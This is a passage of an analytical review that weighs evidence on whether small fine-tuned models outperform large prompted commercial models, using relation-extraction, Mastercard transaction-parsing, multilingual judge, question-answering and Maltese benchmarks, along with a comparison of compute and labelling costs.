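| Benchmark | Relation labels | Tuned Llama 3.2 3B, two examples | Tuned Llama 3.2 3B, no examples | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
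|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIDS | 4 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 79.1 | 79.9 |
| CoNLL04 | 5 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| SemEval | 9 | 88.0 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 70.9 |
| NYT11 | 24 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
| TACRED | 41 | 69.4 | 63.0 | 53.1 | 44.5 |
| Re-DocRED | 96 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 55.9 | 52.3 |
| REBEL | 268 | 92.1 | 90.6 | 68.4 | 54.7 |
| Average | | 84.4 | 82.1 | 69.3 | 66.2 |

The best tuned model had two worked examples in its prompt, which the commercial models lacked. Christou and Tsoumakas therefore also tuned and tested Llama without examples, and it still led on all seven benchmarks. It beat GPT-5.4 by about 13 points on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 12.3 to 13.5, so the choice of test questions can't explain the lead either. The researchers trained each model only once, but retraining would be unlikely to remove a lead of that size.

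The advantage also doesn't depend on using a model that generates text. A RoBERTa encoder with 125 million parameters, trained separately for each benchmark, averaged 82.6 and beat both commercial models on every benchmark.

These controls don't show how much of the lead comes from learning each benchmark's labels. The lead is widest on REBEL, which has 268 labels to choose from. Fine-tuning shows a model how annotators used those labels, while the prompt gave GPT-5.4 and Claude only the label names. Even a model fine-tuned on several benchmarks lost credit on TACRED when it answered "inception" instead of "org:founded", the TACRED label for the same fact.

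The effect is clearest on CoNLL04, where the types of the two names, such as person or organisation, always determine the relation, so a lookup table of type pairs scores 100 without using the sentence. Every model's prompt included the types, but only the tuned models had training data from which to learn the rule. GPT-5.4's seven-point deficit there is therefore weak evidence that it is worse at reading comprehension.

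The researchers also tested the models on one set of biographical text and one of fiction, with small models tuned for that material. People annotated the biographical set, and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, annotated the fiction set.

| Test set | Tuned SmolLM3 3B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographical text, human labels | 91.7 | 83.2 | 72.5 |
| Fiction, all 137 of GPT-4o's labels | 74.9 | 32.4 | 33.4 |
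| Fiction, the 48 intended labels | 75.7 | 44.0 | 44.8 |

The fiction scheme had 48 relations, but GPT-4o added 90 more labels. A model trained on GPT-4o's annotations could learn its labelling habits, as Christou and Tsoumakas acknowledge. The tuned model leads the better commercial model by 41.5 points on the full fiction set and by 8.5 on the human-labelled biographical set. Fiction is also harder to label, so the choice of annotator can't explain the whole gap between these leads. The researchers regard the biographical result as the cleaner check. About 23 per cent of the biographical test examples also occur word for word in that set's training data, but removing them reduced the lead over GPT-5.4 only from 8.5 to 8.3 points.

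### The same models before and after tuning

A tuned Llama and an untuned GPT differ in both model and training. To separate the two effects, researchers can test the same model before and after tuning, as Sekharan and colleagues did with three models on SQuAD 2.0. Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models for the payments company Mastercard in *How Small Can You Go?*.

Their task was to sort the text of a card transaction into ten fields, such as merchant, street and postcode. In "SQ* WAL-MART #1234", for example, "SQ*" is the payment intermediary and "WAL-MART #1234" is the merchant. Experts labelled 8,015 transactions, of which the researchers used 6,125 for training. They tried two prompts on each model, which gave 16 before-and-after pairs. F1 rose in every pair, by 20.8 to 92.1 points. These are the results with the shorter prompt:

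| Model | Parameters | F1 before tuning | F1 after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 0.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.8 billion | 27.1 | 94.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 9.6 | 92.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2 billion | 55.1 | 94.6 |
| Aya | 3.35 billion | 36.6 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 billion | 75.8 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 69.8 | 96.6 |

Tuning narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 75 points to 11. After tuning, the smallest model beat every untuned model in the study, including one with 30 times as many parameters. So for this task, training on a few thousand labelled transactions mattered much more than model size.

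Part of the gain from fine-tuning came from learning the output format. Without tuning, Llama often added an eleventh field that repeated the whole transaction, and Qwen left out fields, although the scoring was lenient and treated a missing field as empty. Mastercard has its own rules, such as removing a city from the end of the merchant's name if it appears elsewhere. The prompts stated these rules, but the untuned models still made many more mistakes in the fields than the tuned ones.

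Huang and colleagues reported each tuned model's score from the point in training where it did best on the test set, which inflates the scores slightly but can't explain gains of 20 points or more. A larger limitation is that they tested no large commercial model, so their results don't show whether the best of the eight tuned models would beat GPT-5.4 or Claude on the same transactions.

### Away from the training data

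A tuned model can lose its advantage when the test labels come from a different source than its training labels. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) used examples generated by GPT models to train judges that grade answers from 1 to 5 against a set of criteria. They tested the judges in English, Spanish and Basque on two benchmarks, RECON and FLASK. RECON's answers and scores came from much the same method as the training data, while people scored the answers in FLASK.

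The table gives the correlation between each judge's scores and the reference scores in English. Latxa is a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque.

| Judge | RECON, untuned | RECON, tuned | FLASK, untuned | FLASK, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | | 0.68 | |

On RECON, the tuned 8B model matched GPT-5.2, which was only prompted. On FLASK, the same model was far behind both GPT-5.2 and the untuned 70B model. Tuning also made the 70B model worse on FLASK and lowered its correlation in Spanish and Basque. With each pass over the training data, it gave more answers the top score of 5. It became slightly better at judging style, such as conciseness, but worse at judging factual accuracy and logic.

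The paper's tables are inconsistent on some of the 70B model's scores. One gives its tuned score on RECON as 0.83 instead of 0.90, and another gives its untuned score on FLASK as 0.52 instead of 0.59. With either set of scores, tuning helped on RECON and hurt on FLASK. A study that used only RECON would have found a small tuned judge as good as a leading commercial model, while a study that used only FLASK would have found it worse.

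Reading-comprehension models also give uneven results away from their training data. Muneeb, Ascher and Bakht (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of 47 Context-Based Question Answer Models Across 8 Diverse Datasets*, downloaded 47 question-answering models and ran them on eight datasets without further tuning. Most of the best ones had trained on SQuAD. The top model, an ELECTRA-large that had trained on SQuAD 2.0, averaged 43 per cent:

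| Dataset | Accuracy of the top model |
|---|---|
| cpgQA, biomedical text | 96.5 |
| BioASQ, short factual answers from biomedical text | 65.9 |
| Question Answer Dataset | 41.6 |
| QuAC, questions in a dialogue | 11.1 |

Other models were best on some datasets. A BERT model led on passages from IELTS, an English-language exam, with 82 per cent, and a DeBERTa model led on two research papers with 31 per cent. Differences among the top eleven models were not statistically significant, and combining models gave no significant improvement.

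Muneeb and colleagues tested neither people nor large prompted models, so we can't tell from their results whether scores fell because the data was unfamiliar or because the questions were harder. Two studies with better controls support unfamiliarity as the explanation for at least some data. Miller and colleagues found that SQuAD systems' scores fell far more than people's did on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. In Fischer and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B beat all three fine-tuned models on three of five datasets outside SQuAD.

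### Which general model, and with what settings

The result also depends on which general model researchers choose. In *MELABenchv1*, Micallef and Borg (2025) compared 55 prompted models with small tuned models of 126 to 300 million parameters on 11 tasks in Maltese, and concluded that the prompted models consistently lag behind. The researchers excluded prompted models with more than 15 billion parameters because of computing limits, so their main comparison covers no large commercial system. The amount of Maltese in a model's training data mattered more than the model's size.

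They also ran a small side test of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024, on 100 examples per task. For three of these tasks, they had a tuned model for comparison, mT5-Small:

| Task | Training examples for the tuned model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Translating from English into Maltese (OPUS-100) | 1,000,000 | Tuned model much better |
| Writing news headlines | 17,782 | About equal |
| Turning structured facts into sentences | 13,211, from noisy machine translation | GPT-4o much better |

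The tuned model did best on the task with the most training data and worst on the task where its data was scarce and of poor quality. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to show that small tuned models do not always beat large language models in Maltese.

Micallef and Borg could not fine-tune a model for the benchmark's reading-comprehension task because it has no Maltese training questions, so the prompted models won without a fine-tuned rival. The best of them, mT0 with 13 billion parameters, answered 81.7 per cent of the 900 multiple-choice questions correctly.

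The age of the rival model matters too. In 2026, Andreakis and colleagues wrote that their tuned 1B model outperforms general models hundreds of times its size on questions about directions. For the large models, they cite evaluations published in 2024 and 2025 by Cohn and Blackwell, who created the benchmark. Large models have improved a great deal since then. The 2024 prompt also tells the model to reply with only the answer and "No yapping", which keeps an ordinary chat model from working out the direction in writing. Rerunning the test with current models would take only 5,760 short questions.

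Christou and Tsoumakas used much newer rivals and scored every system on the full test sets, but they ran the commercial models on default settings. By default, GPT-5.4 answers without reasoning first. They describe this as a low-overhead configuration, and the results don't show what the model can do at higher effort. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 rather than Anthropic's stronger model of the same generation, Claude Opus 4.6, which Sekharan and colleagues tested on SQuAD.

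The researchers limited each reply to 64 tokens, which is ample for a label but very little for a model that reasons before answering. That may be why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely gave a valid label on the general benchmarks, and they left it out of the comparison. One of their own tuned models, SmolLM3 3B, scored 0 in one configuration because it wrote out reasoning instead of a label, and switching the reasoning off raised its score to only 18. The researchers published both scores, along with the replies they collected from the commercial models, so others can check how much the settings mattered.

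GPT-5.4 might also do better if the prompt included a definition and an example of each label. Examples made little difference to recent models on RadQA, but that task only required quoting a passage. They could help more with a scheme of 268 relation names, which is more arbitrary. Without testing this, the 13-point gap compares fine-tuning only with a simple prompt, which is fair for someone who would otherwise use one.

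### What it costs to run each kind of model

A small model can be worth using even if it only ties with a large one, because it needs less computation for each answer. Micallef and Borg estimated the number of arithmetic operations for three of the models on their Maltese tasks:

| Model | Operations to fine-tune | Operations per input |
|---|---|---|
| BERTu, tuned, 126 million parameters | 15,400 trillion | 0.033 trillion |
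| mBERT, tuned, 179 million parameters | 25,000 trillion | 0.041 trillion |
| Aya-101, prompted, 13 billion parameters | 0 | 5.84 trillion |

BERTu saves about 5.8 trillion operations on each input, which offsets the operations used to train it after roughly 2,700 inputs. mBERT takes about 4,300 inputs. A company that processes thousands of documents a day would pass either point quickly, but a researcher with 200 documents would not. These figures are estimated from model size and text length, and they leave out the collection and labelling of the training data.

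Labelling can be expensive. At the pace and pay Stanford set, writing SQuAD's original questions would cost roughly $14,000, not counting the extra answers for the test set. Mastercard needed experts to label its transactions.

Huang and colleagues measured speed on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop computer. Their 23 training runs took about 20 hours each. At the measured rates, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B would need about 23 days to process a million transactions. A tuned Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters would need about six days, but its best F1 is two points lower, 94.75 against 96.75. Scores can also change when a model is deployed on a different system. On a commercial hosting service, most of the tuned models stayed within about a point of their original F1, but the two versions of Aya lost 2.7 and 5.1 points.

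Christou and Tsoumakas estimate about 45 milliseconds per sentence for their three-billion-parameter models on one consumer graphics card. They give no time or price for GPT-5.4 or Claude, so their study doesn't establish how much a tuned model would save. Their models do let an organisation keep its text on its own machines, which for medical or financial records may matter more than the price.

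Mastercard's task suits a tuned model because the ten fields stay the same, the volume is high, and the company has its own labelled examples. A model that scores 96 on this task is a good tool for it, whatever it scores elsewhere. If the company added an eleventh field, it would have to label new examples and train again, whereas the user of a general model could start by changing the prompt. The relation-extraction RoBERTa is even less flexible, because it can't output any label that was missing from its training data. The general models got their lower scores on these benchmarks without any preparation for the tasks, and someone whose questions change from day to day will usually have to use a model that way.
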